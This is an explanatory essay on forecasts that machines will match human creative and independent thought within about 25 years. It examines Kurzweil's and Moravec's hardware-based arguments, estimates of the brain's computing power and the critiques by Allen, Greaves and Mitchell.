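# Could machines reach human-level independent and creative thought within about a quarter of a century?

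## The forecast and its terms

The quarter-century forecast is the prediction that machines will match human thought within about 25 years. Researchers and writers have made it since the 1960s, with deadlines that vary by a decade or so. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who writes about the future of technology, gave one of the fullest versions in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008). He predicted that "within a quarter of a century" machines would show the full range of human intellect, emotions and skills, including musical and other creative aptitudes and physical movement. He also expected machines to claim to have feelings and people to believe them.

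Kurzweil gave two dates in addition to the round figure of a quarter of a century. He predicted that a $1,000 computer would at least match the processing power of the human brain by around 2020, and that people would have largely mastered the software of intelligence by 2029.

### When the quarter of a century ends

Counting 25 years from the 2008 printing gives 2033, but the article has an older history. Make:'s *The Ray Kurzweil Reader* (2005) lists an essay with the same title in a collection that Kurzweil's website published between 2001 and 2003, and Kurzweil was making similar forecasts by 1999. If the 25-year phrase goes back to 1999, the deadline was 2024 and has passed.

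The shared title does not establish when the phrase was written. The 2008 text is at least a revision, because it mentions the completion of the Human Genome Project in 2003 and Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. In Malone (1999), *Discussion between Ray Kurzweil and Kip Crosby, moderated by Mike Malone*, Kurzweil predicted brain-level hardware in 2019 or 2020 and human-level intelligence in 2029. A 25-year deadline set that year would have fallen in 2024, five years earlier than his own forecast. A year later, Kurzweil (2000), in *The Virtual Thomas Edison*, wrote that machines would be as intelligent as humans "within three decades". He kept the same date, so by 2008 the time remaining had fallen from thirty years to about twenty.

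The fairest deadline is therefore 2029, though a literal reading of the 2008 sentence allows until 2033. Kurzweil has not moved the deadline since. His publisher, describing his 2024 book, says AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade. As of 2026, the deadline has passed for his hardware forecast but not for his intelligence forecast.

### Old forecasts and a new one

People who argue about the quarter-century forecast often confuse whether the old forecasts came true with whether someone who makes the same forecast in 2026, with a deadline of about 2051, has good grounds for it.

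Once a forecast's date has passed, anyone can check it against a definition of what it predicted. The overview *Artificial general intelligence* cites a 1965 prediction by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, that machines would be able within twenty years to do any work a man can do. No such machine existed in 1985. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2051 this way, so it has to be judged by the reasons behind it and the current state of the technology.

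One forecast of human-level machine thought can fail while another succeeds, because their deadlines differ. If a machine of the kind Kurzweil described appears in 2040, his forecast will have missed by eleven years, and the forecast made in 2026 will have succeeded with eleven years to spare. Similarly, Simon's error shows that he misjudged the difficulty of the problem in 1965, but it bears on a forecast made sixty years later only to the extent that today's forecasters reason as he did.

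### Human-level, creative and independent thought

A machine has human-level intelligence if it can do the full range of human intellectual work at least as well as people do. This is now called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but almost every forecaster defines AGI differently, so a forecast date means little without its definition.

Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, shows how much room there is. He was reviewing forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-making organisation, and he started from a definition by Vincent Müller and the philosopher Nick Bostrom: an AI system that could do the work of most professions no worse than an ordinary person does it. To make it testable he added numbers. The machine would have to

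- handle 95% of the occupations that the US labour statistics list,
- perform at least as well as the median person paid to do each job,
- need no more than six months of training, and
- cost no more than 10,000 times as much as that person.

Changing the numbers changes the forecast date. Muehlhauser suggests that somebody interested in the job market might ask when machines will be able to do 70% of occupations, with a year of training, for the same cost as a human worker. Somebody worried about losing control of AI might pick a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, and ask when a machine will match the 90th-percentile worker at any price. Few forecasters are this exact. Kurzweil names no occupations and no level of skill, though he demands more than Müller and Bostrom in one respect, since he includes emotions and physical movement.

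Muehlhauser also points out that machines do not acquire human skills evenly. By the time a machine reaches human level in the last occupation on the list, it will probably be far better than people at many of the others. Under any definition of this type, a machine counts as "human-level" only when its weakest skill catches up, and it may be superhuman at most things for years before that.

Kurzweil's forecast concerns what machines will do and what they will claim, and it does not require them to feel anything. He wrote in Scientific American that no objective test can absolutely determine consciousness.

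Creative thought means producing ideas that are new and valuable. The ideas may be new to everyone or only to the thinker, so a student who finds a proof without knowing that Euclid found it first has still thought creatively. Independent thought means choosing problems, planning the work and carrying it out without a person directing or correcting each stage.

A system can be creative or independent without being both. Suppose someone gives a machine Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, which mathematicians have tried to prove since the eighteenth century. If the machine finds a proof by a route no mathematician had thought of, the proof is creative by any reasonable standard, but the machine did not work independently, because people chose the problem and decided it was worth solving. Now suppose another machine runs for a month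 without instructions, picks its own questions about numbers, and proves ten thousand true statements that nobody has any use for. It has worked independently, but its results are not creative because they are new without being valuable. A research mathematician both chooses problems and solves them, and much of the skill lies in knowing which questions are worth the effort.

Kurzweil made a similar distinction from his own experience. In 2000 he described genetic algorithms, programs that imitate evolution by generating many candidate designs, keeping the best and varying them again. General Electric used them on jet engines, and by his account they produced better designs than unaided engineers did. Yet Kurzweil, who used the same techniques as an inventor, said he still felt in charge and saw the programs as another set of tools. He asked when people would come to regard a machine as "the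 true originator of something creative", and he expected the change to come in stages. Machines would remain tools through the 2000s. By 2020 they would be collaborators that follow trends, notice a market opportunity unprompted and propose a product for it. They would reach human-level intelligence by about 2030. Along this path machines mainly gain independence, since the jet-engine programs already produced designs that surprised their users.

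The distinction affects which forecasts count. Müller and Bostrom's definition requires a machine to carry out most professions as well as a typical worker. A machine could meet it and still seldom choose a problem or have a new idea, because many jobs call for little of either. Such a machine would not settle a forecast of independent and creative thought.

### Operations per second, price-performance and Moore's law

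Kurzweil bases his dates on the growth of computing power. A computer's speed can be measured in operations per second, the number of simple steps, such as adding or comparing two numbers, that it completes each second. Older texts give this in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, and newer ones in FLOP/s, which counts arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. The units do not convert exactly, because one instruction can do more or less work than one arithmetic operation, but forecasters who deal in factors of a thousand or a million tend to ignore the difference.

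In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom put the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 at 1.5 trillion (1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup>) operations per second. Kurzweil's estimate for the human brain, 20 million billion (2 × 10<sup>16</sup>), is about 13,000 times as high.

Operations per second measure only how fast a machine works. A program that solves the same problem in a hundredth of the steps makes a computer far more useful without making it faster. Forecasts that extrapolate from hardware miss such gains, and Muehlhauser thought this was perhaps their most important weakness.

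Price-performance is the computing speed that a fixed sum buys, usually $1,000 after adjusting for inflation. Kip Crosby, a historian of computing who took part in the 1999 discussion that Malone moderated, said that a $1,000 computer of that year had in many ways the power of a million-dollar supercomputer from ten years before. That is a thousandfold improvement in ten years, or about one doubling a year, since ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024.

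The choice of $1,000 comes partly from economics. Grace (2015), a researcher who studies AI forecasts, quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec as arguing that human-like machines will pay only once they are cheaper than people, which he took to mean a "brain" priced at about $1,000. She found that threshold much too strict. A $1,000 brain that works forty hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, and it could earn several hundred times that. If price-performance doubles every year, prices take eight or nine years to fall by a factor of several hundred, so a machine would pay for itself long before its price reached $1,000.

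Moore's law is an observation about how quickly the density of transistors, the tiny electronic switches in a chip, increases. A chip with more transistors can do more at once. In the mid-1960s Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that this density was doubling every 12 months. In the mid-1970s he revised the figure to about 24 months. Nothing in physics guarantees this trend, and chip makers helped to sustain it because, as Bostrom notes, they relied on it when deciding what kind of chip to develop next.

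Moore's 24-month doubling is compatible with a yearly doubling of price-performance because Moore counted only transistors. Kurzweil explained in *The Human Machine Merger* that smaller transistors also switch faster. A chip with twice as many transistors, each running twice as fast, does four times the work, and quadrupling in 24 months is the same as doubling every 12.

Kurzweil thought that Moore's law would run out around 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide, and that other designs would take over. To support this, he plotted the price-performance of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century, most of which predate the chip. On his graph, computing speed per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

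These rates produce very different amounts of growth over 25 years. Something that doubles every *d* years grows by a factor of 2<sup>25/*d*</sup> in that time.

| Doubling time | Growth in 25 years |
|---|---|
| 3 years | about 320 times |
| 2 years | about 5,800 times |
| 1 year | about 34 million times |

In 1999 Kurzweil called computers a million times simpler than the brain. Closing that gap takes almost exactly twenty doublings. At one doubling a year, the gap would close in 2019, the date he gave for brain-level hardware, and at one every two years it would close in 2039.

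### Three positions

Forecasters give three main accounts of what decides the date.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, held that AI improves about as fast as researchers get access to faster hardware, and he predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s. Kurzweil held a qualified version of this view, in which computing power was necessary but not sufficient. He allowed about ten more years for the software, which he expected researchers to obtain largely by scanning and copying the brain.

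Others hold that machines lack something that faster chips will not supply. Most of the AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken to by 2016 named software as the main bottleneck. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI researchers' optimism in the field's early years, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks is a prominent doubter today. Luckbox's *When Will Science Achieve AI* reports that when an interviewer asked a group of AI researchers for dates, Kurzweil answered 2029 and Brooks answered 2200.

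The remaining account is that AI now speeds up its own development. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described how a machine that can design better machines would start a loop in which each round goes faster than the one before. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has updated the idea and tries to predict when a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the best human ones. If this account is right, past rates of progress are a poor guide to the next 25 years, because the rate is changing.

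The positions overlap, and a person can hold parts of several. The disagreement comes down to a handful of points:

- How many operations per second does the brain perform? Brain-equivalent computing, the speed that would be enough to do what a brain does, is an estimate that nobody has measured. A higher figure pushes the date back for Moravec and hardly matters to someone who thinks that the right algorithms are missing.
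- Does ability follow computing power? Moravec's forecast needs it to. If ability depends mainly on discoveries that come at irregular intervals, a graph of price-performance gives the date of a fast computer and no more.
- Can machines think creatively and work independently, or do they still need people to choose the problems and correct the work? The self-acceleration account leans hardest on this, because a system that waits for a person at every stage can speed up research only as fast as that person can keep up.
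- Could people trust machines that have no fear of death with hazardous tasks? A machine can enter a burning reactor at no risk to a life, but fear is also part of what makes a human worker careful. Two people who agree on every date may disagree about this, since a machine can be able to do a job and still be the wrong one to send.

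## The argument from computing power

Moravec formed his view of computing power in the early 1970s, when he was trying to make a computer judge distances from pairs of images. His mainframe was far too slow to do this in real time, and he concluded that matching a whole nervous system would take much more computing power still. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that most AI researchers disagreed. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of the field, held that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times as powerful.

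Moravec came to the opposite conclusion. The growth of computing power, he wrote in *Power and Presence* (1998), sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. His argument, much of which Kurzweil and Bostrom share, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The human brain does a finite amount of computing, and a machine that can do as much could, with the right program, do what the brain does.
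2. The price of computing falls along a steady curve, so a forecaster can estimate when a given amount will become affordable.
3. AI programs get better as researchers get faster hardware.
4. Human-level machines will therefore appear at about the time that researchers can afford computers as powerful as the brain, or soon after.

The first premise assumes that the mind arises entirely from physical processes and that computers can simulate those processes. Moravec stated both assumptions in his 2008 *Scientific American* article "Rise of the Robots" and acknowledged that brilliant people could disagree about them. He wrote that he would be proved wrong if computers became powerful enough to match the whole brain but still could not master some human or animal skill. Researchers would then have to look for an ability that brains have and computers lack, but he had so far seen no evidence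 of one.

### Estimating the brain from the retina

To give a date, the argument needs a figure for the brain's computing power. Nobody understood how the brain does most of its work, so Moravec looked for nervous tissue whose job scientists understood and engineers had already imitated. He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Besides cells that sense light, it contains circuits that detect edges, where brightness changes across the image, and motion, where it changes over time. The optic nerve carries the results to the brain along about a million fibres, one for each small patch of the image.

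In 1998 Moravec calculated as follows:

1. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or one motion.
2. The retina makes about a million detections for each image, so a computer would need 100 million instructions to do the same.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second. Matching it therefore takes 1,000 million instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
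4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching the brain therefore takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second.

The first three steps compare the retina with programs that do the same job. Moravec had written such programs for years, but the steps still leave some room for error. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he estimated that a detection takes "a few hundred" instructions, which would make the result several times larger.

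The last step is much weaker, because it assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina, whatever the tissue is for. Moravec himself called it "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". The result also depends on whether he scales by number of neurons or by volume. By his 2004 account, in the mid-1980s he used the number of neurons and got 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second for the brain. In the 1990s he used volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10<sup>14</sup>. The tenfold increase came from the change of method, not from a new measurement of the brain.

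Other choices would change the figure again. Moravec's 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, which makes the total 10<sup>12</sup>. Scaling by volume is just as uncertain. In 2008 he described a retina two centimetres across and half a millimetre thick, but he counted only the tenth of a millimetre that processes images. That tissue weighs 0.02 grams, and the brain weighs 75,000 times as much. Counting the full thickness would have lowered the ratio to roughly 10,000 and the total to 10<sup>13</sup>. He had a reason to leave out the cells that only sense light, but his method can still produce anything from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup>, depending on choices that the biology does not settle.

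Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS machine, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why the two players were about equal. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and if Moravec's estimate had been ten times higher, the efficiency needed to explain the result would have been one three-hundredth, which sounds about as plausible.

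Moravec also checked his estimate against memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte for each MIPS, which again points to 100 million MIPS. However, the byte is a guess, and the ratio reflects what computer buyers find convenient. In 2005 Bostrom reported better support from researchers who had reproduced the early stages of hearing in software. They also arrived at about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second for the whole brain, though they too had to scale up from one sense.

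### Counting connections

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. The result, 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, is 200 times Moravec's figure. In *Scientific American* in 2008, he gave the same number but wrote that it came from brain regions that scientists had already simulated.

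Other people who count connections use different inputs. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle, in *Brain limits*, assumed ten times as many connections as Kurzweil but only about 10 impulses per second through each, and arrived at 10<sup>16</sup>. His total is close to Kurzweil's only because the two differences nearly cancel out.

Bostrom used a similar count for an upper limit. He assumed 100 billion neurons, 5,000 synapses on each, 100 signals per second and five bits of information per signal, or roughly 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. He thought the true requirement might be far lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together to be noticed above the background noise, and a computer would not need to copy all that repetition. He took Moravec's retina-based figure of 10<sup>14</sup> as his lower limit, since he saw no reason to think the retina less efficient than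 the rest of the brain. The real figure might even be lower, because edge detection is a basic task that evolution has probably optimised well.

| Estimate | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, early 1970s | Switching operations in the brain | 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10<sup>14</sup> |
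| Kurzweil, 2001 | Connections and their speed | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Bostrom, 1997, upper limit | Synapses, signals and bits per signal | 10<sup>17</sup> |

The estimates differ partly because they describe different tasks. Moravec's figure allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he doubted was enough to simulate one. He assumed efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons achieves together. Bostrom's upper limit is for simulating every neuron individually. In the *Singularity is Near Appendix*, from his 2005 book, Kurzweil kept 10<sup>16</sup> for reproducing what each brain region does, but exceeded Bostrom's limit by allowing 10<sup>19</sup> for simulating the important details of every neuron and connection.

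Anyone who wants to use the low figure therefore has to know more about the brain. A programmer can copy a neuron without knowing what it is for, but has to know what a thousand neurons do to replace them with a short program. Bostrom saw that this could undermine the low figure. If people can find the short programs only after building a whole artificial brain, the programs will come too late to reduce the computing power needed to build it.

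### From estimates to dates

In 1997 Bostrom calculated that the fastest supercomputers would reach 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second between 2004 and 2008 and 10<sup>17</sup> between 2015 and 2024. The earlier date in each pair assumes that speed doubles every 12 months, and the later one every 18. He allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to such machines.

Computers reached the lower threshold on schedule. By October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, but Bostrom noted in a postscript that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In 2008 he added that he had meant only to outline the case for superintelligence by 2033, which he considered less than 50% likely. His estimate was for more than human-level intelligence, since he defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains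 in practically every field.

Moravec had predicted that supercomputers would soon be powerful enough for human-level thought, but that nobody would use them for it because their owners needed them for physics. He would therefore not have counted Blue Gene as a failed test. He was waiting for machines cheaper than people, and he expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. Kurzweil likewise expected supercomputers to match the brain first, by 2010, and personal computers to follow in 2020.

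Kurzweil also argued that errors in estimating the brain's computing power hardly matter, since even a mistake of several orders of magnitude moves the date by relatively few years. This is true only if the price of computing falls quickly. If the estimate is a thousand times too low, computing power per dollar must double ten more times. That takes ten years at one doubling a year, but at one doubling every two years it takes twenty, which is most of the quarter-century.

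### The price curve and the law of accelerating returns

Moravec plotted the computing power per dollar of about 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. Computing power per dollar doubled every two years in the decades after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months in the late 1990s.

Moravec knew that experts kept predicting an end to this progress. In the mid-1970s, engineers warned that chip details three micrometres wide were close to the limit because they were barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to print them. Manufacturers switched to shorter wavelengths, improved their materials and designs, and made faster progress than before. Similar warnings appeared in 1996, and Moravec expected the industry to get round those limits too, since laboratories already had alternatives and there was plenty of money to develop them.

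Kurzweil offered a general explanation, the law of accelerating returns. In his view, technology is an evolutionary process in which each generation of tools speeds up work on the next. Engineers use computers to design chips, for example, so better computers lead sooner to better chips. Any single technology follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as it approaches its limits. Then another technology replaces it and growth continues. Kurzweil counted five technologies in the history of computing, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth.

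He also put the law into equations. Let *V* be the computing power that a fixed sum buys and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the power available:

*V* = *c*<sub>1</sub>*W* and d*W*/d*t* = *c*<sub>2</sub>*V*

Substituting the first equation into the second gives d*W*/d*t* = *c*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub>*W*, so knowledge grows in proportion to itself. This is ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. Kurzweil then added spending on computing, which he assumed was also growing exponentially. With more machines at work each year, the percentage growth rate of knowledge rises and its doubling time keeps shrinking, a pattern he called double exponential growth.

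Kurzweil then fitted a curve to the machines of the twentieth century:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10<sup>*x*</sup>, where *x* = 6 × 3.4<sup>(year − 1900)/100</sup> − 11

For 2023 this gives about 10<sup>16</sup>, close to his figure for the brain, and that part of the essay lists 2023 as the date for a brain-equivalent $1,000 computer. Elsewhere in the essay he gave the date as 2020, for which the formula gives about 10<sup>15</sup>, less than a tenth of his figure for the brain. His projection beyond 2000 also assumed that computers would switch to a kind of calculation suited to neural networks, which are programs loosely modelled on networks of neurons. He thought this would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary calculation, an advantage equal to about six years of progress.

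The weakest part of the model is the assumption that computing power stays proportional to knowledge. Kurzweil considered this conservative because separate inventions multiply each other's effects. But the easy improvements may come first, so each further gain requires more knowledge than the last. The doubling time could then stop shrinking or start to lengthen, even as knowledge grew. Data on past machines can show that this had not happened by 2000, but the equations provide no reason why it could not happen later.

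### Why better hardware should bring better AI

General computing power grew by a factor of 100,000 between 1960 and 1990, yet AI progressed slowly. This looks like strong evidence against the third premise, but Moravec replied that AI researchers had not been using the faster machines. Their programs ran at about 1 MIPS throughout those thirty years.

Moravec wrote that AI researchers' budgets per machine fell as fast as computer prices from the mid-1960s to the late 1980s, so they got cheaper computers instead of faster ones. In the mid-1960s, Cold War defence funding gave them access to $10 million supercomputers. They had $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. By 1990 a $1,000 low-end personal computer delivered 1 MIPS, and there was no need to buy anything cheaper. The power available to an AI program then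 doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998.

Progress picked up at the same time. Computers began to read printed text and recognise speech, and robot vehicles drove across the country. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

Moravec's most direct evidence came from computer vision. A 1-MIPS machine could follow a white line, a 10-MIPS machine could track complex grey patches, and a 100-MIPS machine could guide a vehicle along a road. Programs that found three-dimensional objects in a cluttered scene already existed, but they took about an hour at 10 MIPS. At 10,000 MIPS the same work would take under four seconds, so these laboratory demonstrations could become usable on a moving robot without any new theory.

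In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec replied to people who thought existing hardware was sufficient. He found their view plausible for reasoning but "preposterous for sensing", because the eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second, enough to overwhelm the computers of the time.

The thirty-year stall explains well why early AI disappointed people, but it does not establish that hardware was the only thing missing. Methods also changed in the 1990s. In the late 1980s, character-reading programs on 10-MIPS machines relied on hand-built feature detectors. Once machines passed 100 MIPS, programs could learn unfamiliar typefaces from examples. Moravec reasonably held that faster hardware made learning practical, but somebody still had to invent the learning methods. He attributed progress in computer chess to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could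 examine, together with "a handful of good ideas". If a skill still needs an idea that nobody has had, faster hardware may not produce it.

### Where the software was to come from

Moravec expected software to improve in small steps. Evolution had produced the human brain through a long series of working animals, with no theory to guide it, and he thought engineers could do the same by building a series of increasingly capable robots. He also expected the robots to learn most of what they knew. The human genome contains only a few billion bits, too few to specify the wiring of 100 billion neurons, so he inferred that much of the brain's organisation comes from experience. Large computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, would do the learning under human supervision, and manufacturers would copy the results into any number of machines.

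Kurzweil called sufficient processing power "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He considered software the more important problem and wanted to solve it by copying the brain. Researchers would freeze a dying person's brain, preferably just before death, slice it thinly and record every neuron and connection. He expected that scanners would later do the same for living brains, and that by about 2030 robots the size of blood cells would map the brain from inside its capillaries. He compared the task to the Human Genome Project, which would have taken thousands of years at its initial speed but finished on time because sequencing became much faster.

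Faster scanning could produce a complete map of the brain, as faster sequencing produced a complete genome, but somebody would still have to work out which details matter and how they produce thought. Kurzweil expected this to be manageable because each brain region is highly redundant and engineers had already copied the brain's early stages of sound processing for speech recognition.

Bostrom thought researchers would need much less than a full map of the brain. They would need to discover the brain's learning rules and its structure at birth, build a network on the same principles, and let it learn from cameras, microphones and contact with people. He cited evidence that brain tissue is highly adaptable. For instance, when scientists redirected visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. His "wild guess" was that the necessary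 neuroscience would take about fifteen years, until 2012. He doubted that backpropagation, the usual method of training artificial neural networks, would be adequate, because it worked for up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly beyond that.

AI has taken a route closer to Moravec's. Today's leading models are very large neural networks that developers train on huge collections of text, images and computer code. The training method, backpropagation, adjusts each connection to reduce the network's errors. Nobody derived the models' design from a scan of a human brain. Kurzweil suggested something similar in 2001, that neural networks might learn by reading all the world's literature, but he considered copying the brain the more compelling prospect.

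This history supports the claim that faster hardware could lead to capable software without a theory of the mind or a map of the brain. It also makes it harder to define the point at which computers match the brain. Moravec and Kurzweil compared the brain with a $1,000 computer running a finished program. Training a model now takes an enormous amount of computing, and each use of it takes much less, so a forecaster has to decide which to compare with the brain.

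## The argument that something other than computing power is missing

John McCarthy thought that AI lacked theories, not faster computers. Moravec recalled him joking that the field needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec preferred to buy more computing power. In 1974 he worked out that a project on the scale of the Apollo Moon programme could connect a million single-chip computers within about ten years, for a few billion dollars. Researchers would develop the algorithms on the machine as it grew.

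Forecasters can put a date on Moravec's project because chip prices fall predictably, but they can't predict when someone will make the Einstein-level breakthroughs McCarthy thought were needed. If he was right, human-level intelligence could come decades before or after hardware that matches the brain's computing power.

Few people would now defend his claim that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough. Today's leading AI systems need vastly more than the 1 MIPS those machines delivered, and nobody has found a program that does similar work at that speed. The narrower claim that someone still has to find the right software, however fast the hardware gets, survives. Kurzweil granted this in Edge's *The Singularity*, where he called a fast machine without that software "an extremely fast calculator". He and his critics disagreed about how soon the software would come.

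### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *Technology Review*. They were responding to Kurzweil's forecast of a "singularity" around 2045, when machines would surpass all human capabilities, a stronger condition than the human-level intelligence he expected by 2029. Allen and Greaves thought the singularity might happen one day but would take a very long time.

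AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their reasoning in steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and researchers could get the software in one of three ways:

- They could understand the brain in detail. Allen and Greaves thought that scientists were only scraping the surface.
- They could copy a brain. But a scan shows how the parts are arranged, and a working copy also depends on knowing how each part behaves.
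- They could build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves saw no sign that AI research was close to this or that it was improving exponentially.

Allen and Greaves proposed a "complexity brake" to explain why progress would stay slow. The deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, so each step takes more work than the last. This is the reverse of Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, in which each generation of tools makes the next one easier to build. Allen and Greaves added that science moves irregularly. *Existential risk from AI* quotes their statement that major conceptual breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted". One of their examples from brain science was the discovery of long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a connection between neurons after repeated use.

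In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book, since the essay cited only an article from 2001. He then addressed the essay's objections. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints long extracts from both sides.

Allen and Greaves had said that the law of accelerating returns was not a physical law and would work only until it stopped working. Kurzweil compared the law to the laws of thermodynamics, which let physicists predict the behaviour of a gas very precisely even though nobody can predict where a single particle will go. He argued that the overall trend in technology is likewise predictable, even though individual projects are not.

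A gas is predictable because it contains so many particles that their differences cancel out. The price of computing may be predictable for a similar reason, since thousands of engineers contribute to it. But if human-level AI depends on a handful of major discoveries, there are too few for their differences to average out, so progress towards it would be harder to predict.

Kurzweil also denied that the brain could be as complicated as Allen and Greaves claimed. Like Moravec, he argued from the small size of the genome, which holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information. A separate design for every neural circuit would take hundreds of trillions of bytes. He concluded that the brain must repeat a small number of patterns many times, with about a billion similar pattern-recognising circuits in the cortex.

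This is a good argument that the brain's design is short, but it doesn't show that anyone can find the design quickly. A twenty-character password is also short, but that doesn't make it easy to guess. Kurzweil himself granted that the translation from genome to brain "is not straightforward".

AI Impacts points out that Allen and Greaves gave too little evidence about rates of progress for a reader to judge whether 2045 was too soon. Even if progress is slow and much work remains, the work may still be finished by a given date, and nobody can tell without knowing how fast it is going and how much is left.

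One premise of Allen and Greaves's 2011 argument was that software of this kind "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". Developers have since built systems that converse, write programs and solve mathematical problems without that understanding, using an approach that Allen and Greaves thought was far from success. They could still be right about the abilities that machines lack, but anyone who makes the argument today has to explain why those abilities need a theory of cognition when so many others did not.

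### Mitchell's four fallacies

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute in the United States, asked in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) why AI researchers so often expect success too soon. She quoted McCarthy's remark in 2006, fifty years after the workshop that founded the field, that "AI was harder than we thought". She traced the overconfidence to four fallacies.

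Hubert Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. People hailed the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as first steps towards general AI. Hubert Dreyfus thought the obstacle was common sense. In the 1980s companies built expert systems, programs made of rules that human specialists had written down. The programs failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists also relied on knowledge they did not know they were using, and so never wrote down.

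The objection is strong against Deep Blue, which could only play chess. It is weaker against GPT-3, because the language models that followed it used the same basic method and improved at many different tasks at once. That is closer to what one would expect if there were a continuum.

**Easy things are easy and hard things are hard.** People find it easy to recognise a face or walk down a crowded pavement, and hard to play Go. For machines, the reverse has often been true. Herbert Simon claimed that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than 100 milliseconds, "the time it takes you to recognize your mother". Mitchell replied that much of the difficulty lies in the fast, unconscious processing that Simon set aside. When researchers at Google DeepMind described Go as one of the most challenging domains, the psychologist Gary Marcus gave charades as a counterexample, because it requires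 acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking.

AI researchers call this reversal Moravec's paradox. Moravec thought perception looks easy because it evolved over a billion years, and he concluded that machines would need far more computing power to match it. Mitchell concluded that people underestimate how complicated their own minds are. The observation is consistent with both positions, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

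The computer scientist Drew McDermott coined the phrase "wishful mnemonics" in 1976 for the habit of naming parts of a program after human abilities. A researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what needs proving. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and then seeing whether anyone could show that it understood something. Mitchell found the same habit in an IBM executive's claim that Watson could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and in the names of tests. Some of the machines that beat human scores on "reading comprehension" tests did so by using statistical patterns in the questions to get the right answers without understanding the text.

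Readers of forecasts have reason to be careful with test results, because a high score on a test named after an ability may be evidence of something much more limited. That possibility does not show that the ability is absent. To find out whether it is, researchers have to write new questions that can't be answered with shortcuts.

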